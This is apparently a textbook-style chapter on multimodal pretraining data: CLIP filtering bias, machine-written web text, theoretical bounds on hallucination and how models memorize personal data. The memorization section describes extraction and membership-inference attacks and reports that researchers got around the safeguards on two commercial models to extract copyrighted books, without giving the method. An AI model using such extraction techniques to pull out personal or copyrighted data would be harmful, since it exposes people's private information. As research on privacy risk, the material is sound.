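LAION-400M had already gone through a filter that CommonPool leaves to its users. The filter passes the image and the caption through an existing CLIP model, which turns them into lists of numbers u and v, and computes their cosine similarity,

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

It keeps the pair if s exceeds a cutoff. LAION-400M used 0.3. A common choice for CommonPool is whatever cutoff keeps the best-scoring 30%.

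Developers filter this way because it improves accuracy. At CommonPool's full size, Gadre and colleagues trained a CLIP model on the unfiltered data and reached 72.3% on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing what is in a photograph. Training on the top 30% of pairs raised accuracy to 76.4%. When they also required the images to resemble those in ImageNet, accuracy rose to 79.2% with only 1.4 billion pairs. The definition of a good pair therefore depended partly on what improved ImageNet accuracy.

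Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied the 30% rule to the small version of CommonPool to see what it discards. They used Amazon's software to estimate the gender and age of people in about 11,000 images with one face. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more images of men than of women. Afterwards there were 63.9% more, because the share of images that passed was 3.8 percentage points higher for men. The researchers call this exclusion amplification. When they estimated gender a different way, the male surplus grew from about 26% to 39%.

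Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions that named other identities. The filter also removed more images of older women and younger men than of younger women and older men. By estimated race, Asian faces passed least often, followed by white, Latino and Black faces, so the filter did not remove every underrepresented group at a higher rate.

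Language is the clearest case because the cause is known. The original CLIP learned from English captions, so its scores for other languages are less reliable. In one sample, 35.5% of captions were in English. The filter kept 48% of these but only 30% of all pairs, which implies that English makes up roughly 57% of the filtered set. The mechanism is probably similar for groups of people, since CLIP gives high scores to combinations that resemble its training data, which contained stereotypes. *LAION-5B* (2022) cites examples in which a malicious caption scored higher than a harmless one, and warns that filtering by similarity might exacerbate CLIP's biases. Owners of websites about different groups may also write alt-text with different levels of care, and Hong and colleagues could not separate this effect from CLIP's.

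Does the choice of data still matter when models differ in other ways? Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models that covered 26 datasets, 55 architectures and sizes from about 100 million to 5 billion parameters. Each of their 26 tests takes two groups, X and Y, and checks which one the model associates more with pleasant things:

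d = (mean of a over X − mean of a over Y) / (standard deviation of a over both).

Here a is an item's average similarity to pleasant words or pictures minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones.

A regression on all 3,406 results found no significant effect of architecture, model size or dataset size, but the dataset family did matter. Compared with models trained on CC12M, d was 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION data, 0.40 higher for CommonPool and 0.61 higher for DFN. CC12M's makers had replaced people's names with the word "person", while a neural network trained for the purpose had selected DFN's pairs. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for performance tends to increase bias.

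Their evidence that the dataset matters is stronger than their evidence against filters. The datasets differ in sources and captions as well as filtering, and nobody varied the filter alone. The regression also includes tests that compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, where a high score mostly reflects ordinary knowledge. On those tests, stronger associations correlated with better performance on other tasks (0.44 to 0.82). For race, the correlation was significant in only one of four combinations of images and text, and for gender it was negative in two. Some of the extra "bias" linked to filtered datasets may therefore come from better learning of harmless associations.

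Such associations affect what a model retrieves. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, measured whether each of thousands of face images lay closer to pleasant or unpleasant words in a model, then had the model retrieve the 500 sentences that best matched the face. Across 114 analyses of this and related kinds, the association had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the tone or content of the results. Much of this agreement is unsurprising, since both measurements rely on the same similarities, but it means an image search built on such a model can reproduce the bias without further training.

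### False and unsupported text

Alt-text is often a poor description of its image. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text and 10.9% of the rest had uninformative text, such as "blank". Many site owners write alt-text to rank higher in search results. A shop might label a photograph of an empty kitchen "best refrigerator deals". A model that learns to write captions from such pairs learns to mention a refrigerator that isn't there. The CLIP filter removes captions unrelated to the image, but refrigerators are associated with kitchens, so this pair may well pass.

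Developers can replace alt-text with captions written by a model. These captions describe the image more fully, but each added detail may be wrong. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA's captions often mentioned objects that were not in the image. If those captions had been used as training data, the next model would have learned to associate the images with the absent objects. Current models make fewer such errors.

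Girrbach and colleagues used a newer model, InternVL3-8B, to caption all 200 million people in their bounding boxes, for analysis rather than training. They selected it because GPT-5.1 chose its captions over those of three other models. This comparison ranks the models but doesn't measure how often the best one is wrong. In some images where human annotators chose "unclear", the team's gender classifier assigned a definite gender based on clothing, although most of the person was hidden. A caption that inferred gender this way would present an unsupported guess as an observation.

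Ordinary web pages also increasingly contain model-written text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detectors of machine-written text on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. They corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by measuring how often they wrongly flagged pages from before 2022. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

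The study measured how common such text is, not whether it is true, so many of these pages may be accurate. People may also have written some of them and used a model only for revision. Still, such pages can bring hallucinations into pretraining data. A model generates a false statement, someone publishes it, Common Crawl copies the page, and next-token prediction makes the statement more probable in the next model. If several sites publish the same false statement from one model, the repetition looks like independent agreement. CommonPool mostly avoids this problem because its snapshots end in November 2022, but a dataset collected the same way today would not.

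### What repairs at this stage cost

Removing harmful items works best when they are easy to recognize, and even then it comes late. In December 2023, LAION withdrew its LAION-5B dataset after the researcher David Thiel found images of child sexual abuse in it. In August 2024, it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without links to the detected images. The new version protects future users, but it doesn't affect copies already downloaded or models already trained. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, according to CommonPool's makers.

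Removing near-copies has less of a downside, and it can even improve accuracy. In a test by Gadre and colleagues, strict deduplication cut a set of 128 million pairs to 29.6 million and raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 22.7%. When they had already applied the CLIP filter, however, the same strict setting gave 25.2% accuracy, compared with 28.8% under a milder setting. Deduplication also has a privacy benefit, covered in the section on how pretraining stores personal data.

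Blurring faces only slightly reduces performance on recognition tests. It lowered ImageNet accuracy from 28.7% to 28.2% with one CLIP filter and from 20.9% to 19.6% with another. Average performance over all tests fell by only 0.3 points in both cases. Gadre and colleagues expect a larger drop for models that have to generate faces. Blurring is worth doing, but it leaves documents and captions untouched and misses faces in at least 100 million images. A better detector would miss fewer. Gadre and colleagues, who built CommonPool, found that Amazon's detector caught the faces in 93.8% of the images that had any, compared with 90.5% for the free detector they used.

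**Rebalancing** the data addresses bias closer to its origin, but no one has yet measured its effect on accuracy at this scale. Deleting one in six of the boxes with men would equalize the totals for men and women in LAION-400M, but it would leave the gender balance for most individual words as skewed as before. The regression suggests that the balance for each word is what matters. White people appear about four times as often as the next largest group, so equalizing those two groups by deletion would discard three quarters of the boxes labeled white. Showing a model the rarer images more often avoids this loss but gives it more chances to memorize them.

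Recaptioning could weaken some harmful associations, since InternVL3's captions for LAION-400M rarely used crime-related words and were positive in tone overall. It would also remove many names. But it would spread the captioner's errors through the whole dataset and require running a large model on every image. Developers should at least check a random sample of the new captions against the images before training on them.

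**Filters adjusted by group** would use a separate cutoff for each group so that all groups pass at the same rate. In the CLIP-filter audit, this would have kept the surplus of men at 42%, its level before filtering, instead of letting it grow to 64%. It would also admit some image-text pairs with lower scores, with an unknown effect on accuracy, and it requires group labels for every image. More than half of the boxes around people in LAION-400M had no clear race or ethnicity label, so the adjustment would leave many people out.

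Another option is to avoid a ready-made filter. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, trained a CLIP model on all the data, used it to score every pair, and then continued training with the best-scoring 30% or 40% at double weight, repeating the process several times. On 11.5 million pairs from CommonPool, the resulting model outperformed one trained only on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had selected. Because low-scoring pairs stay in the training data, no group disappears at a cutoff. But the scores still come from a model trained on the same unbalanced web data, so the weighting could favor the same groups. The experiment was also small and tested performance rather than bias.

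Filtering out machine-written text involves a similar tradeoff. Visokay and colleagues found such text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites and 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. A developer could therefore reduce it by favoring well-connected sites, but would lose small businesses, local organizations and personal pages. Detectors are more direct, but one of the two in the study caught only 15% of the machine-written text in a non-English benchmark, so the researchers used it only for English. A filter built on that detector would remove machine-written text from the English part of a dataset but leave most of it in the rest.

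## Why pretraining produces false statements

Even if developers removed every false sentence from its web data, a base model would still produce false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate why with an invented sentence saying that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" works well because people often write such sentences. But a program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will mostly produce false ones, since few combinations of person, meal and day match a lunch that really happened. Pretraining teaches a model to predict likely next words, as the keyboard does, and people then use the model to write whole sentences.

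In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a general lower limit on how often pretrained models produce false statements. They did so by turning a model that writes text into a classifier that judges it. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### From writing statements to judging them

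Let X be a set of plausible texts, made up of valid texts V and errors E. The training text follows a probability distribution p with no errors, so p(E) = 0. The model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err = p̂(E), is the probability that it generates a false text.

Now imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The task is to label each item as valid or not. The language model can do this without further training. Label a text valid if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. The cutoff is the probability of picking any particular error at random, so a text above it looks more like real writing than like a random error. If err_iiv is the share of items this rule mislabels ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), then

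err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term is δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts above the cutoff.

The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mislabeled item. If the rule labels an error as valid, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the rule rejects a valid text, the model has given that text a low probability. Suppose valid texts with low probabilities make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the test. When δ is small, the model also generates low-probability texts about 30% of the time. Valid texts can account for only a little of that 30%, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

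Kalai and colleagues also prove a version with prompts. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

### What the calibration term means

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The δ in the inequality measures miscalibration in a weaker sense. If the model gives the texts in T a total probability of 70% and they make up 60% of the training distribution, δ is 0.1.

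Pretraining tends to make δ small. In this example, multiplying the probabilities of all the texts in T by a number slightly below 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would reduce the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier, so a large δ means that a simple adjustment would improve the model. A small δ doesn't guarantee a good model, because a model that has learned nothing and gives every text in X the same probability also has a δ of zero.

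Experiments support the idea that base models are calibrated on whole answers as well as single tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, so when confidence was about 70%, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time. Models were often miscalibrated when they reasoned before answering, or after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the calibrated cases by the same kind of easy improvement, which a model can make only if it can predict its likely answers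 before it starts writing. They proved part of this explanation and conjecture the rest.

### Birthdays that are not in the data

A birthday written in a fixed format has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training data never mentions a person's birthday, no pattern in the data reveals it. The classifier can do no better than chance on dates for that person, so it mislabels half of them. Doubling that rate gives an error rate of about 1, consistent with a guessed date being wrong 364 times out of 365. If a fifth of the questions that the model answers with a date concern such people, about a fifth of those answers should be false.

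The remaining problem is to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the data, which Good-Turing estimation addresses. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a biologist nets 100 fish and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that the next fish belongs to a new species is about 20%. Catching many species only once suggests that many others are still uncaught.

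Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to facts in work they first released in 2023. They showed that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If half of all posts about people's lunches report something that no other post mentions, about half of the model's own statements about lunches should be false. Their model had no prompts and no way to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both, and proved that with a probability of at least 99%

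err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and E_c is the set of wrong answers to prompt c. The singleton rate sr is the number of prompts answered exactly once, divided by N. The 2 is the number of valid responses, which are the right date and "I don't know".

If sr = 20%, N = 100 million examples and δ = 0, the second term is 2/364, or 0.5%, and the third is 1.5%, so the model gives false answers at least about 18% of the time. With a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8% and the lower bound falls to under 8%. The 20% that Kalai and colleagues quote is therefore an approximation for large datasets.

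This result uses singletons, the people mentioned once, to estimate how many people are missing from the data altogether. It doesn't imply that the model gets the singletons' birthdays wrong, since it may have memorized them. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training can't depend on answers that are absent from the data, so those answers can be treated as if they were chosen at random after training. The supplement also describes a calibrated algorithm that almost reaches the limit. It memorizes every answer in the data. For every other question, it says "I don't know" as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a date at random. In the example above, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

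The estimate also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as those questions appear in the training data, so a user who asks only about celebrities should see far fewer errors. It assumes independent samples too, but developers delete copies before training. This can turn a repeated fact into a singleton, so counting singletons in a cleaned dataset could overstate how much is missing.

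Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 film records that each listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half of what perfect calibration would imply, but the models also became less calibrated as the share rose, which the inequality allows for. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but can't confirm the 20% figure for a large model trained on the web.

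### Missing facts, poor models and copied errors

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. Cleaner data doesn't help, since the proof assumes perfect data. More data helps only if it contains the missing facts, and it often also adds new people with facts of their own. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections that follow a power law, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

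Models also produce false statements when they can't represent a pattern or represent it badly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart and must be wrong at least half the time. More training text wouldn't help, but a model that reads more of the sentence would get both right.

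Modern models have subtler versions of this problem. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A model typically receives such a word as a few fragments, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

The singleton bound probably doesn't explain invented references either. Publications tend to appear in many places, such as CVs, indexes and other papers, so few should occur only once in the training data, and the bound gives no reason to expect many errors. Yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles poorly, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

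A model can also copy errors from its data, such as conspiracy theories, common misconceptions and the machine-written falsehoods described in the previous section. Cleaner data directly helps reduce these errors. A better architecture may make them worse, since a model that fits its data more closely can reproduce the errors more closely.

| Cause | Cleaner data | More data | Better architecture |
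|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts missing from the data | No effect | Helps if it contains those facts | No effect |
| Patterns the model represents poorly | Little effect | Little effect if the model can't represent the pattern | Helps |
| Errors copied from the data | Helps | Helps only if it is more accurate | Little effect, or worse |

Kalai and colleagues also mention false answers to problems that no computer could solve in a reasonable time, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, and to questions unlike anything in the training data. The section on connecting images to a language model covers further causes of false statements about images.

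### Where the bound stops applying

The inequality doesn't make hallucination inevitable in every system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a database of answers that says "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes an error, but its δ is large because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that researchers must check the theorems' conditions for each model and question. The 20% may therefore not apply to a released assistant, whose later training no longer aims only to match the distribution of text.

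A model can lose calibration without becoming truthful, however. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but also raised calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. The tuned models lost calibration by becoming overconfident. A model that withholds doubtful answers also loses calibration, and the inequality represents both changes as a larger δ.

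Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, make a stronger claim, which is that giving up calibration doesn't help unless the model also stops going beyond its training data. They call the probability of generating a statement that isn't in the data the innovation rate, g(U), where U is the set of unseen statements. If at most K statements are true, then with probability at least 1 − γ the hallucination rate g(H) satisfies

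g(H) ≥ g(U) · (1 − K/(γ|U|)).

If K is one millionth of |U|, then with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of what the model adds to its data is false. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so more data can't eliminate hallucination as long as the model keeps going beyond that data.

This result depends on the strong assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, because a model that has learned addition can add two numbers it has never seen together. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that their framework does not define truth by meaning and counts as a "fact" anything the source of the data might have contained. They also found that innovation closely tracked hallucination in small models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, but the judges assessed only whether a generated text could be a review. Their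 theorem is best read as applying to arbitrary facts, where it agrees with Kalai and colleagues, since a model that abstains on birthdays missing from its training data adds no new dates.

### Avoiding errors and covering the language

A model that only ever outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but it is useless. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a model can avoid all errors and still be able to produce everything valid. They treat the set of valid texts as an unknown language K, one of a known list of candidates. After training on a set of examples S, the model can output some set of texts G. It is consistent if G contains nothing outside the unseen part of K, and it has breadth if G contains all of that part:

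consistency: G ⊆ K \ S  breadth: G ⊇ K \ S.

Suppose the examples so far are 4, 8 and 12, and the language could be either the multiples of 4 or all even numbers. A model that outputs 16 is correct either way. One that also outputs 6 would cover more of the even numbers, but it might be wrong. More examples would resolve this case, since a 6 or a 10 would eventually appear if the language were all even numbers. But Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most infinite lists of candidate languages, no amount of data lets a large class of models, including next-token predictors, achieve both consistency (producing only valid outputs) and breadth (covering the whole language). Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had shown earlier in 2024 that consistency alone is possible for any countable list, but their algorithm gave up more and more of the language to stay correct.

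Later work shows that the conflict depends on how much breadth one demands. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, describe a newer algorithm that covers at least half of the language, measured by density, and makes only finitely many errors for any countable list. Half is the best possible guarantee, because the examples may use up the other half and the algorithm isn't allowed to repeat them. If the model must cover the language by a deadline, it can keep hallucination rare but can't eliminate it, according to *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026).

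Allowing a model to make errors doesn't always increase its breadth either. Panigrahi and colleagues constructed an uncountable list of languages that a model can generate correctly while covering a vanishing share of each, and no rate of hallucination guarantees a larger share. These lists are mathematical constructions, and results about the limit don't give an error rate for a model trained on a finite dataset. But they show that correct examples, however many, don't guarantee a model that is both error-free and complete.

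### What pretraining can fix

Developers can remove known falsehoods, add sources that contain missing facts, improve how the model represents text, and repeat some of the data. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small models on 10,000 synthetic biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. In one T5 model, the hallucination rate fell by about 40% because the repetition shifted probability toward facts the model had learned well. The model's accuracy at completing a given fact stayed about the same, whereas it kept improving slowly without the repetition.

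Late repetition helped the two T5 models but increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, which improved by 8% to 10% when the repetition came early. These were old, small models in fine-tuning, so the result justifies testing repetition in pretraining but not yet relying on it there. Repetition also makes a model more likely to bring up the repeated facts unprompted and increases the privacy risk described in the next section.

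Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining data isn't enough to prevent false statements. A calibrated model learns to say "I don't know" about as often as writers do in similar contexts, and people who write obituaries usually know the date of birth. The model therefore learns to state a date in obituaries, even for people whose dates it has never seen. To abstain when it doesn't know the answer, it needs training that depends on what it has and hasn't learned, which the section on fine-tuning covers.

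Pretraining text also lacks labeled examples of false statements. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a model given invalid texts marked as invalid, along with valid ones, can achieve both consistency and breadth for any countable list of candidates. Feedback in later training can supply such labels, although graders that give no credit for "I don't know" lead models to keep guessing (see the section on preference training).

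A model can look facts up only at deployment, but the lookup doesn't always require information beyond the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that a database built only from the training data could reduce invented references, because that data already contains the titles and the model recalls them unreliably.

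## How pretraining stores personal data

A model can recite some of its training text word for word, even though it has to guess most people's birthdays. The training text includes personal data because filters miss many of the phone numbers, addresses and résumés on web pages. Suppose a page gives someone's seven-digit phone number. Before training on that page, a model gives each possible digit about the same probability, so the whole number has a probability of about 1 in 10 million. If training raises the probability of each correct digit to 90%, the probability of the whole number becomes 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Given the text that comes before the number, the model will then produce the number in about half of its attempts.

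### When a high probability counts as memorization

The phone number is an easy case because nothing except the page could have revealed it. Most text is partly predictable, and a model can finish "She was born in Paris, the capital of" without having seen that sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore define memorization by comparison. For a passage y of ℓ tokens that follows a prompt p, they compute the probability that the model generates it,

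q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) · q(y₂ | p, y₁) · … · q(y_ℓ | p, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁).

A training passage counts as memorized if the model assigns it a probability too high to be explained by how well the model predicts similar passages it has never seen.

Without that comparison, a tester can mistake other abilities for memory. One earlier method searched for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counted the sentence as memorized if the prompt was shorter. The method succeeded on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 13B, then did just as well with something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

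Their own test scores N unseen passages of the same kind, called controls, and computes

p̂ = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If none of 999 controls reaches the passage's score, p̂ is 0.001. A tester who claims memorization only when p̂ is this low will wrongly flag, on average, at most one in a thousand unseen passages.

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training. Given 50 tokens, the model completed the next 10 exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was due to predictable text. For exact matches of the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Long matches are therefore much better evidence of memorization, at least for ordinary prose. A match on a phone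 number would still be evidence despite its short length, because the digits are so hard to predict.

### Extraction, membership inference and reconstruction

Researchers use three kinds of test, which differ in what the tester already has. In verbatim extraction, the tester supplies the beginning of a training passage and checks whether the model continues it exactly. The usual version uses 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). In membership inference, the tester has the complete record and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. In reconstruction, the tester has only partial information, such as an image's caption, and tries to recover a close copy of the record.

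The near-chance results of earlier membership inference on large models could have meant that the methods were weak or that the models revealed little. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each record, some of these reference models had trained on it and others had not. The test compares the two groups through the ratio

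Λ = p(loss | record in training) / p(loss | record not in training),

where the loss measures how badly the model under test predicts the record. A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training set.

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. For models trained in a typical way, with one pass through the data, the best AUC was 0.699. The strong test beat guessing, so weak methods were part of the problem, but even a test that used a lot of compute gave unreliable answers about most records.

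Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 records that the test scored as most likely to be training data. Of these, 713 were in the training set, but a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them would have required about 230,000 attempts. A model can therefore carry a trace of a record that it will practically never output. That trace matters if being in the training set is itself sensitive, as with a set of one clinic's patients, but much less for a crawl of the whole web.

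Cooper and colleagues found a similar gap in books. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later novel by the same author. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% of it was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some passages that counted as memorized were so improbable that generating them would take longer than the age of the universe. The model had memorized practically none of *Killer Instinct*, another book in its training data.

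### What makes a passage easier to extract

Several years ago, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that more training text can be extracted from a model when the model is larger, the text appears more often in the training data, or the prompt is longer, according to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025).

Repetition matters because each encounter pushes the weights toward the same tokens again. Hayes and colleagues compared two models trained on the same total amount of text. The AUC was 0.620 for the model that went through the whole dataset once and 0.744 for the model that went through half of it twice. Records that came late in training were also easier to detect than early ones, which later updates had partly overwritten.

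Larger models can store more details that help predict only one document. With the dataset fixed at about 8.3 million examples, membership inference worked better as the models grew. When the dataset grew in proportion to the model, this pattern disappeared, and the AUC fell from 0.699 at 85 million parameters to 0.553 at 1 billion. So model size matters mainly relative to the amount of training data. A longer prompt makes it easier to extract memorized text because it matches fewer documents. Thousands of pages contain "You can reach me at", but the 50 tokens before a particular phone number may occur on only one page.

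Finished products can also reproduce long passages, even though their developers train them to refuse such requests and filter their output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. In single runs with different settings, they recovered the following shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

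| System | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers first had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. They tried eleven copyrighted books, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is also an extreme case, since the web has many copies and quotations of it. The results show that commercial models can store whole books, but not how often an ordinary user would come across a stranger's address.

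### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's total capacity by training small models on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. If a trained model gives a string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, specifying the string takes only 100 more bits, so the model has stored the other 604.

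The total each model stored rose with the size of the dataset, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits for synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits on random data with its own family of models. The figure evidently depends on the architecture, the training and the data.

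Even at the highest estimate, 3.6 bits per parameter, a model cannot store most of its training data. A model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, as one Llama 3 model did, that is about 0.002 bits per token. But this low average doesn't prevent the model from storing particular people's data. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so 1% of the model's capacity could hold more than eight million such numbers, not counting the names that go with them.

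For real text, Morris and colleagues subtract what a model could have predicted from general knowledge. They call the remainder unintended memorization, and for a text x they estimate it in bits as

log₂ [ max(p_model(x), p_ref(x)) / p_ref(x) ],

where p_ref comes from a reference model trained on much more data. As the dataset grew past the model's capacity, memorization of individual texts fell and the model relied more on patterns that many texts share.

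### Why image models differ

Contrastive models such as CLIP could leak personal data by linking a face to a name, even though they generate no text or images for a tester to extract. If a photograph's caption contains a name, learning the face that goes with it helps the model match the photograph to the caption. The model would leak that link by ranking the right name highest for a photograph of a stranger. The training objective implies this risk, but not how often such leaks occur. Blurring faces doesn't remove all personal information from these models. Hong and colleagues note that models trained on CommonPool with its faces blurred still classified people's race and gender far better than chance. The dataset's creators suspect that the models use other parts of the image or faces that the blurring missed.

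Diffusion models can reproduce whole training images. Researchers have used training captions to make Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen generate near-copies of the original pictures. In theory, a perfectly trained model would produce only copies, because the best possible way to remove noise from a fixed set of images leads every noisy picture back to one of them. This does not explain why most generated images look new.

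Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that training usually stops before a model memorizes its training images. They trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grayscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest. The models needed about 100,000 steps to produce good faces, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per photograph, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000.

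This happens because neural networks learn smooth functions before irregular ones. The features that faces share form the smooth part of the solution, and the exact position of each training image forms the irregular part. More images make the irregular part harder to fit, so it takes longer to learn. Larger datasets delayed copying even when Bonnaire and colleagues used every image at every step, so the delay isn't explained by the model seeing each image less often. Larger models learned both parts sooner.

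Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tested this account on color photographs of animals and vehicles, with models of up to 201 million parameters. Copying again began later with larger datasets and sooner with larger models. They also tested a standard measure of image quality, which compares generated pictures with real ones. It gave almost the same score whether or not the real pictures came from the training set, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice when a model starts to copy.

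The theory describes the average image, and Stable Diffusion's near-copies are exceptions to it. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier research linking such copies to duplicated images, and *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) cites research linking them to very specific captions. Captions plausibly matter because an unusual one singles out a few images, so the model in effect learns a tiny dataset for that prompt. However, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found that, on artificial data generated by fixed rules, models reproduced common training examples earlier than rare ones.

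### Removing duplicates

If repetition makes text easier to extract, deleting copies should protect privacy. Morris and colleagues' experiment on web text suggests that deduplication can work very well. They cut a dataset that its makers had already deduplicated into 64-token sequences, then removed the 1% to 2% of sequences that had become identical. When trained on small datasets, their models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the dataset grew, the completion rate fell until it nearly equaled the rate for unseen text, and the models' remaining successes came from predictable text rather than memorization.

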